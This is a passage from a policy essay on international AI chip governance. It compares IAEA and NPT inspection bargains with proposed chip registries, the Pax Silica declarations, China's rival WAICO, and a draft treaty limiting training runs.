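None of this could have replaced Fable 5 in June, and a European model of that quality will take years to produce. The new data centres will also mostly need American-designed chips, so allies will still depend on Washington, but losing access to new chips would take years to hurt them, whereas losing access to a model can hurt them within hours. An ally may find that change worthwhile, since a modest domestic model is enough to keep essential services running during a dispute.

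In a chip regime, a domestic fallback makes a cut-off less harmful, so an ally can accept a higher risk of one, but it also reduces the benefit of joining. If European models and computing gave an ally 1 of the 3.5 that it would get as a member, joining would add only 2.5, and the ally would stay out even if it trusted Washington completely. The sponsor would then have to offer something that Europe cannot make for itself.

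## The IAEA bargain: technology in return for inspection

In the 1950s the United States had civilian nuclear technology that most of its allies wanted but could not yet build. President Eisenhower offered in 1953 to share it under international supervision, and the IAEA opened four years later. States that take part accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections an international body uses to check that they keep their commitments. In return they can get help with nuclear power, medicine and research. Most plans for an international AI agency copy some part of this bargain.

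### What the texts promise

Under the IAEA's 1956 statute, a government that wants a research reactor can ask the agency for help getting fuel, equipment and experts. If the agency's Board of Governors approves, the government signs an agreement that rules out military use and gives inspectors access to the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material. If the government breaks the agreement and doesn't correct the problem, the Board can stop the help and ask for the equipment back. The Board must also report the breach to the UN Security Council.

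These inspections covered only what a state had placed under such an agreement. A government could admit inspectors to an imported reactor but keep them out of one it had built nearby.

Some of the statute's protections would suit a chip regime. Inspectors may not disclose industrial secrets. The Board always includes the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a chip regime could similarly reserve seats for the countries that control chokepoints. A state that leaves the agency remains bound by its project agreements, so it can't accept a reactor and then escape inspection by resigning.

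The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, extended inspections much further. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material it made itself. In return, Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

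The treaty is far more exact about members' obligations than about the technology promised in return. A new member must begin negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins and have it in force within 18 months, but the treaty doesn't require any supplier to sell anyone a reactor, and it sets no deadline or price for sales.

States have since signed several kinds of agreement with the agency.

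| Agreement | Who has one | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Item-specific safeguards | India, Pakistan, Israel | Only the sites and material listed |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Civilian sites that the state offers |
| Additional Protocol | More than 140 states | Undeclared activities as well, through wider reporting and short-notice visits |

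The Additional Protocol was a response to Iraq's large secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that agency inspectors visited regularly. They had been checking the material Iraq declared, and none of it was missing. In 1997 the Board approved a model protocol under which states also report on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice. A chip registry that covers only declared chips would have the same weakness as the agency's inspections before 1997.

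### How inspectors account for uranium

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktake. Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If the count is 1,012 kg, the plant has to explain whether the 8 kg difference is uranium stuck in the pipes, measurement error or a real loss.

The plant sends the agency an itemised list of its material, giving the type, quantity, form and location, and any changes since the last report (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

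Measurement error is a serious problem at the largest plants. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A big reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kg a year. A 1% measurement error could leave 80 kg unaccounted for, enough for ten bombs, even if no one had stolen any. Chips are much easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually.

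The agency also compares what a state reports with information from other sources. Krawec describes a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries by hand. She considers this the easiest tool to copy for AI, because nobody's permission is needed to build it. Epoch AI's public catalogues of chips and data centres already do part of the job.

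Accounting did detect cheating in North Korea, where inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure and with a promise of Soviet power reactors, which never arrived. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors gave other governments more than a decade of warning but couldn't make North Korea stop.

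The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Its regular budget for safeguards is roughly €150 million a year, about the price of 6,000 H100s.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. A buyer outside the treaty could therefore put the imported material under safeguards and still run a separate weapons programme.

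In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. Like Wassenaar, it works by consensus and leaves licensing decisions to the exporting government. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which made nuclear trade an excludable benefit.

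The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in September 2008, after three years of American diplomacy. India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and left the other eight reactors uninspected. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that held out until the last days, and American officials pressed them hard to agree.

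Supporters of the exception for India argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, which it did. Critics replied that India had received the main reward for joining the NPT without joining, and Pakistan soon asked for the same treatment. Both sides were right, but the critics' point matters more for a chip regime. States that had given up the option of nuclear weapons saw India, a large market, negotiate better terms from outside the treaty. US allies could make the same complaint about Washington's decision in December 2025 to let China buy some of Nvidia's advanced chips while asking allies to restrict their own sales.

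### What allies demanded before they joined

West Germany, Italy and Japan, American allies with growing nuclear industries, had reservations about signing the NPT. They feared that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspection too, except those with direct national security significance.

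The European allies also wanted to keep their existing inspectors. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, already checked their plants, and the NPT allows states to negotiate safeguards "individually or together with other States". Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom does part of the checking and the agency verifies its findings. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the NPT together in May 1975. Japan ratified a year later, after obtaining similar treatment for its national system.

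Allies were also wary of a permanent commitment. Negotiators replaced the draft's unlimited duration with a 25-year term, and members extended the treaty indefinitely only in 1995, after they had seen how it worked.

These concessions are the most useful part of the nuclear record for a chip regime, because they addressed complaints that Dutch and Korean firms would probably make today. Johnson offered to accept inspections that the treaty did not require of the United States, whereas the American defence bill's tracking provisions leave out chips on American soil. Inspecting a few American sites would be a small burden on Washington. An EU inspectorate could check European data centres, and partners could test a sample of its work.

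### Pressure and protection

Allies also joined because they depended on American protection. Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that the United States got West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to withdraw that protection. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when Washington was withdrawing troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in early 1976, after American officials threatened its security ties and the financing of its reactors.

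Using data from 1945 to 2000, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller (2014) found that American sanctions worked mostly as a threat. After Congress wrote the sanctions into law in the 1970s, the states that started weapons programmes were mainly those with little American trade or protection to lose.

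Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that the two superpowers had colluded to stop other states from getting the bomb, each putting pressure on its own allies and clients. If they are right, the NPT is a poor example of purely voluntary joining. But by the test of inducements and threats, many allies were probably still better off, because their neighbours gave up the bomb too.

### Whether the technology helped

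The IAEA itself gives states little in return for accepting inspection. Its technical cooperation fund has a target of roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or some €600,000 each. Most of the money goes to fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water. States outside the NPT can also receive help, as Pakistan long has. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had received more than $55 million between 1997 and 2007, when the United States listed all four as sponsors of terrorism.

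*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found that countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann had reported a similar result in 2009 for more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, with the strongest effect in countries that faced security threats.

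Neither study settles whether the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has more reason than others to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the statistics could partly reflect which governments asked. Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes give a state more technical skill but also make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

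The NPT has a better record. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) estimated that ratifying it made a state less likely to pursue weapons, even after they accounted for states with no interest in weapons being more likely to sign. Together, these studies support guarantees, sanctions and treaty commitments more than technical help. Technical help may still have made the treaty easier for governments to defend at home, which statistics on weapons programmes would not show.

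### When sharing technology can stop a race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) model the bargain between a technology leader and a laggard that could race to catch up, at some risk to everyone. The leader can offer knowledge with peaceful uses if the laggard gives up the race, but the same knowledge may help the laggard race later.

An example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows why the bargain needs inspectors. Suppose winning the race is worth 20 to the laggard, which must spend 2 to race and has a 20% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 20% of 20, minus 2, or 2. The leader offers technology worth 3 in return for not racing, so an honest laggard accepts. But if the technology also raises the laggard's chance of winning to 35%, racing becomes worth 5, and a laggard that takes the technology and races in secret can expect 3 + 5 = 8. If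 inspectors catch it in time, it loses the technology and the 2 it spent.

Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught reaches 50%. The figure depends heavily on what the leader shares.

| What the leader shares | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Technology that doesn't help in the race and can be withdrawn | 29% |
| Technology that helps in the race and can be withdrawn | 50% |
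| Technology that helps in the race and can't be withdrawn | 71% |

Cancer treatment belongs near the top of this table and an enrichment plant near the bottom. For AI, a sponsor that offers to put chips in the recipient's country needs better inspectors than one that offers access to a hosted model.

### Proposals for an international AI agency

Belfield's International AI Agency is the most detailed proposal. It would set the standards that states must meet under his Secure Chips Agreement and check compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also share the technology's benefits by helping members with skills, computing infrastructure and projects for the public good. He proposed building the agency in five phases.

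| Phase | What Belfield proposed in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government institutes test new frontier models | The American and British institutes do, by agreement with developers |
| 2 | The institutes share data and harmonise their tests | Common methods for the easier tests |
| 3 | AI summits agree on risk thresholds and safeguards | Declarations, but no binding thresholds |
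| 4 | An agency monitors compliance, partly by remote checks | Not started |
| 5 | Trial audits of data centres | No international audits |

The slow progress doesn't discredit the plan, which Belfield expected to take years or decades. He points out that the IAEA didn't adopt its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. AI may advance too quickly for such a long process.

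Calls for such an agency multiplied in 2026. In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a body modelled on the IAEA at the New Delhi AI summit (Kalak, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, 2026). In May the company backed a US-led body with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 2 July Altman proposed a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. Four days later the law professor Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall called that "not nothing" but argued for a global agency. They think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states (Chesterman and Hall, 2026).

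Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July that he was no great supporter of what some call AI governance. He doubted that anyone could manage developments in Russia, China and the United States together. He prefers to work with leading companies on certain minimum guarantees, as his agency does with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom. His objection applies more strongly to a body that regulates algorithms everywhere than to one that counts chips.

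Interest at the United Nations grew in the autumn. In September Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for secretary-general, said that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons and that the United States and China needed to reach an agreement, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). The September call by leaders from 21 countries also raised the idea of a new institution. In November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

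### Uranium and chips compared

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. But Akash Wasil, writing in Lawfare, considers the IAEA a useful model because it verifies what states do, whereas many other scientific bodies only carry out or review research. How well the comparison holds depends on which feature is being compared.

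| | Nuclear technology | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each dual-use item the suppliers' group controls | One to three firms at many steps |
| Civilian demand | About 30 countries run nuclear power stations | Nearly every country uses AI |
| Ageing | Uranium and plutonium last for thousands of years or more | Chips lose much of their value in a few years |
| What an inspector can see | Quantity and enrichment | Number and location, but little about use |
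| Who already has the capability | Five states had tested a bomb by 1968 | Companies, mostly in the United States and China |

The supplier counts Belfield collected support the proponents' case, but this concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which concentration makes controls feasible is getting shorter, while the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed.

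Most countries will never build a nuclear power station, so they gave up little by accepting safeguards, and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them little in return. Chips would be a much stronger reward because demand for them is wider, but for the same reason inspections would reach ordinary commerce in every rich country.

Chips age, which helps the sponsor of a chip regime, whereas nuclear inspectors have to watch the same plutonium for generations. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

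The sceptics' strongest argument is that an inspector can learn less from a chip than from a uranium sample. The sample shows how far someone has enriched the uranium, and power stations rarely need more than 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%. A chip looks the same whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

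Belfield answers that training depends on physical hardware, so inspectors can monitor training as they monitor uranium enrichment. He describes a proposal to send calculations to randomly chosen chips, which would return results late if they were busy with a secret training run. Late results could reveal the run, but governments would still have to test the resulting model.

Krawec rates a hardware inventory for AI as currently having low feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one. This seems to contradict the researchers who think a chip registry would take less than a year. But the obstacle she identifies is political, and a group of willing allies could remove it among themselves.

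An inspection agency could also struggle to hire staff. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The pay gap matters much more for an agency that tests models than for one that checks a chip registry, because reading identifiers from chips doesn't take a senior AI engineer.

The condition in the last row of the table is the hardest for an agency to change. In 1968 the two rivals with most of the nuclear weapons both wanted to keep other states from getting them, and both sat on the IAEA's Board. Belfield expects his agency to consist of American allies without China, because of the rivalry over chips and fears of espionage, while OpenAI's proposal includes China. Leaving China out makes agreement easier, but the agency could not inspect the main competitor, and allied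 companies would complain about a burden their Chinese rivals do not carry.

The countries with nuclear weapons still have them, more than half a century after promising in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament. Belfield concedes that critics could call a chip agreement unfair for dividing states in a similar way. An ally would have reason to ask what limits American developers would accept, since the Article VI promise has no deadline and has proved easy to postpone.

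### Inspectors with a great-power dispute

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the two sides nearly always inspected each other, while 47% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors. They favour a new AI organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring and visits when something looks wrong. Their figures cover which mechanisms negotiators chose but don't measure which worked best.

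They also observe that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. Under their proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger a visit automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. An ally hosting a large American-owned data centre might welcome that, because it would not have to choose between ignoring a suspicion and offending Washington.

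In Iran, inspection succeeded technically but diplomacy failed. Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. A year later, Iran still had not told the agency what had happened to the sites or the uranium, according to Geo News (2026), and the agency had halted inspections at the undamaged sites in February on safety grounds.

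In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written soon after the first strikes, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage would give an AI agency access to chip supply chains and the largest data centres, but he doesn't think that would be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Sceptics can add that the IAEA's Board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first Israeli attack, and that Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. A government with a hostile neighbour will remember that when asked to list its data centres. The Netherlands and Japan have no such reason to fear the United States or each other, so they could accept inspection by their partners at much less risk than Iran did.

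## How many countries join, and how much they promise

The Netherlands and Japan could accept each other's inspectors at little risk, but a chip regime limited to such close partners would leave out many of the places where smugglers buy and resell chips. Including those places usually means asking less of every member. An agreement's breadth is the number of countries in it. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined its depth as how far it makes those countries depart from what they would have done anyway, so a promise to publish figures that a government already publishes has no depth.

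### Why more members usually means weaker promises

Suppose ten countries are negotiating how many foreign inspections of data centres each must accept every year, and the number has to be the same for all of them. The keenest would accept ten, the next nine, and so on down to the most reluctant, which would accept one.

| Inspections required of each member | Countries that join | Total inspections a year |
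|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

A rule of five inspections a year produces three times as many inspections as the rule that everyone would accept, but it leaves out four countries, where smugglers can work undisturbed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members each decide on their own sales, resembles the top row.

If each country instead accepted as many inspections as it was willing to bear, all ten would join and there would be 55 inspections. In 2004, Michael Gilligan used a formal model to show that the conflict between how many countries join and how much they promise depends largely on every member having the same obligation. When obligations can differ, admitting a reluctant country doesn't have to weaken the commitments of keener ones.

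A country willing to accept five inspections has an incentive to say it will accept only one. Tiers of commitment therefore work best when each higher tier brings a larger reward. Countries that only buy chips might keep a registry in return for easier licences, while countries with large cloud industries might also accept audits in return for priority on scarce new chips. Countries that choose their own tier have less to complain about than they did under the US diffusion rule, in which Washington assigned countries to tiers.

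### Binding nobody until enough have joined

In the example of the five allies, an ally got 4 by staying out while the others joined, and 1 by joining them. Suppose the treaty binds nobody until all five have ratified it. An ally that refuses then gets 0 because the regime never starts, and an ally that joins gets 1, so all five join without any extra reward. Treaty lawyers call this rule a minimum participation clause.

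The clause fails if the others would go ahead anyway. With a burden of 3 instead of 4, four allies would each gain 1 by dropping the clause and starting without the fifth. The fifth ally can foresee this and would get 4 by holding out but 2 by joining, so it refuses and waits for them to give in.

So the clause is most believable for a country that the regime can't do without. A ban on selling advanced lithography machines is pointless without the Netherlands, so the other members would have good reason to abandon it if the Dutch stayed out. Nobody would believe a threat to abandon a chip registry because Malaysia had refused to sign.

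Requiring every indispensable country to ratify a treaty gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force after 30 years. A chip treaty could limit this problem by dividing its obligations into parts that take effect separately. For example, controls on lithography machines could take effect only once the Netherlands ratified, while the registry started without it.

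### Starting with the chokepoints

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a small group of states keen to cooperate can often reach a deeper agreement by starting alone and admitting others later than by inviting everyone at once. The founders write the rules, and latecomers have to accept them or stay out. For chips, the natural founders are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which together control nearly every chokepoint in the supply chain.

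Taiwan would be difficult to include because most governments don't recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a chip agreement could do the same. A country that joined late, such as Singapore or Brazil, would have to accept inspection rules it had no part in writing, so the founders would probably need to offer a better reward or reopen some of the rules.

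The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined most of these devices. It took effect only after at least 11 countries and blocs, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and both joined within two years. Every UN member has since ratified it. The protocol's task was easier than a chip regime's would be, because companies soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals.

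### What Pax Silica's members have signed

Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department, is the largest attempt so far to organise allies around the AI supply chain. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Only three of the seven control major chokepoints in that supply chain. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes members chosen for what each can contribute: minerals from Australia, chip design from Israel and Britain, energy and capital from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and engineers from India.

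The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long, and its signatories mostly "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "believe". Their firmest commitment is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. The declaration has no list of goods, deadlines, monitoring or penalties, and it does not require members to register chips, admit inspectors or test models.

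The group grew quickly. In late June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission joined. France had at first opposed the EU's participation, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Kazakhstan signed on 25 June and called itself the first country in its region to join, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, though Brookings counts 24.

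At the same June meeting, 35 governments signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. That is a move away from compute governance. A signatory that later wanted compulsory testing of new models would have to explain how this fitted with the statement.

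The third document is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. They agreed on a description of two kinds of asset to protect. One is sensitive technology, including goods, software, know-how and manufacturing ability whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors an advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience, and called for each country to enforce its own rules more strongly.

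| Document | Signatories | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | A shared preference for growth over strict rules |
| Pax Silica Declaration, from December 2025 | 24 or 25 | Shared aims for secure supply chains |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Shared descriptions of what to protect, and five proposed working groups |

None of these documents creates a legal duty. The San Francisco text imposes no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out.

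Fewer countries sign when the text is more specific, as the trade-off would predict. This is only weak evidence for the trade-off, because the State Department called the November meeting a "Founders Retreat" and may not have asked later members to sign. Either way, the Netherlands and Germany have not signed the only document meant to define what members should protect.

The San Francisco text could still become useful, because a chip regime needs members to agree on what they are controlling. The ten countries have made a start, though "manufacturing capabilities" is still far from a definition a customs officer could apply. A project in Panama comes closer to tracking shipments. In August the State Department invited bids for this "Silicon Highway", which would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and speed up trusted cargo. Bureaucracy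 Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no confirmed award by mid-November. Faster customs clearance for verified shippers is the kind of excludable benefit a registry could offer.

### What membership has been worth

Governments give up almost nothing by joining Pax Silica, so the participation condition is easy to meet. Its growth shows that many governments will sign a friendly statement with Washington, but provides very little evidence about whether they would accept inspections.

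The rewards are also modest. Members can get "concierge" help with buying American AI products and see shared investment opportunities. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much, if any, had been appropriated or spent. Split evenly among 25 members, the full sum would give each $10 million, enough for about 330 H100s at $30,000 each.

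The Netherlands had good reason to hope for more from signing. Earlier in 2026, the Atlantic Council described it as a partner that had not signed despite repeated American overtures. It signed in June, two months after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) said that membership would bring more AI financing and high-tech jobs, and help the country keep its leading role in chips. In early December, Dutch ministers were still lobbying to keep the act out of the defence bill.

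Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department named it among the five countries that would need licences for advanced AI chips. The State Department runs Pax Silica and Commerce issues the licences, so the two departments may have failed to coordinate. Even so, a government considering a deeper agreement will ask why a founding member was treated no better than Thailand.

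Some rewards are also unpopular at home. Pax Silica includes plans for a technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against it as the ten governments signed the pact in San Francisco.

### The letter and China's rival group

China set up its own organisation in July 2026, when 29 countries meeting in Shanghai founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes it as pitched at the Global South. President Xi Jinping used the launch to promote China's open-weight models. Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both groups.

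On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the version TechCentral carried, the letter says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes a Pax Silica signature as a commitment that a country can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official confirmed the letter's aim to Reuters. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first. Later accounts that Washington "warned" its partners claim more than Reuters reported.

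The letter would deepen the agreement after countries had already joined. Suppose Kazakhstan values American cooperation at 3 and Chinese cooperation at 2, so belonging to both groups is worth 5. If Washington makes it choose, it should pick the American group, but it is then 2 worse off than before the letter, so the demand is a threat by the earlier test. The threat is also fragile, because China could win Kazakhstan over by raising its offer from 2 to anything above 3.

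The draft never names China, and its wording covers far more than China. Brookings notes that "duplicative" initiatives could include projects that allies start among themselves. It wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool computing, testing and major training runs while staying in Pax Silica, and it expects that Washington might respond with licence conditions on advanced chips. A registry run by allies could meet the same objection. Several governments that have signed Pax Silica, including the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and Singapore, also signed the September call for compulsory testing and a possible new international institution. Under a broad reading of the letter, Washington could ask them to drop their support for the call.

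### Countries that deal with both sides

Kazakhstan did not appear to change course. Four days after the Reuters report, its academy of sciences and China's agreed to build a joint AI research platform, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still presented the two relationships as an asset. Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO but wants American technology too. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said in August that American companies offer the most advanced chips and models, that China offers much cheaper open models, and that "we would like to have access to both".

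It is sensible for a country that buys AI to use both American and Chinese suppliers. It can use a Chinese model for tax forms and still rent American chips for something harder, and having two suppliers protects it if either cuts it off. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but asks whether governments should bet on policies that may not outlast President Trump. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, think Southeast Asian countries can keep both options open if they first organise themselves better.

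A chip regime can accommodate countries like Kazakhstan if its conditions cover their chips and not their ties to other countries. Washington's legitimate concern in Kazakhstan is that American chips might end up serving the Chinese military. A registry, location checks and a list of who rents the chips would address that concern directly, whereas leaving WAICO would not. Kazakhstan could accept all three measures and go on using Chinese models. An exclusivity rule would keep Kazakhstan out, and the regime would be unable to track the chips there.

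The case for exclusivity is stronger when members share secrets. A government that runs joint AI projects with Chinese state institutes is more likely to leak early warnings about American models. That is a reason to keep such a country out of the tier that receives the warnings, while still letting it join the tier that tracks chips.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that these "swing states" are flexible enough to build trust on several sides and bring competing regimes closer together. So far Kazakhstan's double membership has produced useful projects for Kazakhstan, but no visible agreement between the two groups.

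### A much deeper design

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its plan is close to the opposite of Pax Silica. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the race to superintelligence until developers could proceed safely. Members would accept intrusive checks because they don't trust each other.

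The central rule bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of smaller runs down to 10^22. Training GPT-4 used about 21 times the limit, and training Grok 4 used about 500 times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at anything close to the scale of recent years.

To enforce this, members would track chips and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored owner could not easily reach that total. But 16 H100s cost less than $500,000, and the limit is about 60 times lower than the one-megawatt threshold that other researchers suggest for a registry, so it would cover universities and small companies.

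The draft also bans some research, including work on algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Without such a ban, better algorithms would weaken a limit measured in FLOP. Checking compliance with the ban would mean monitoring what scientists work on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

If members had good reason to believe that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was heading towards superintelligence, they could take "protective actions". These start with measures such as sanctions and go as far as sabotage and military force against data centres. The authors reason that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere.

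#### Would countries join it willingly?

How many countries join and how much they promise depend mostly on how dangerous their governments think AI is. Suppose a government believes that the agreement would reduce its country's future prosperity by 10%, and that a catastrophe would destroy all of it. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% without the agreement and 3% with it, the country can expect 85% of its potential prosperity without the agreement and 87% with it (97% of 90%), so the government should want the agreement. If it puts the risks at 5% and 1%, the figures are 95% and 89%, and it should refuse.

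If the United States and China had already agreed, a smaller ally such as the Netherlands could not undo the limits by refusing to join. It would get most of the safety either way and might face sanctions if it stayed out, so it would join. Whether it joined willingly would depend on its prior estimate of the risk. A Dutch government that put the risk at 15% would be better off than with no agreement, while one that put it at 5% would be signing the same text under coercion.

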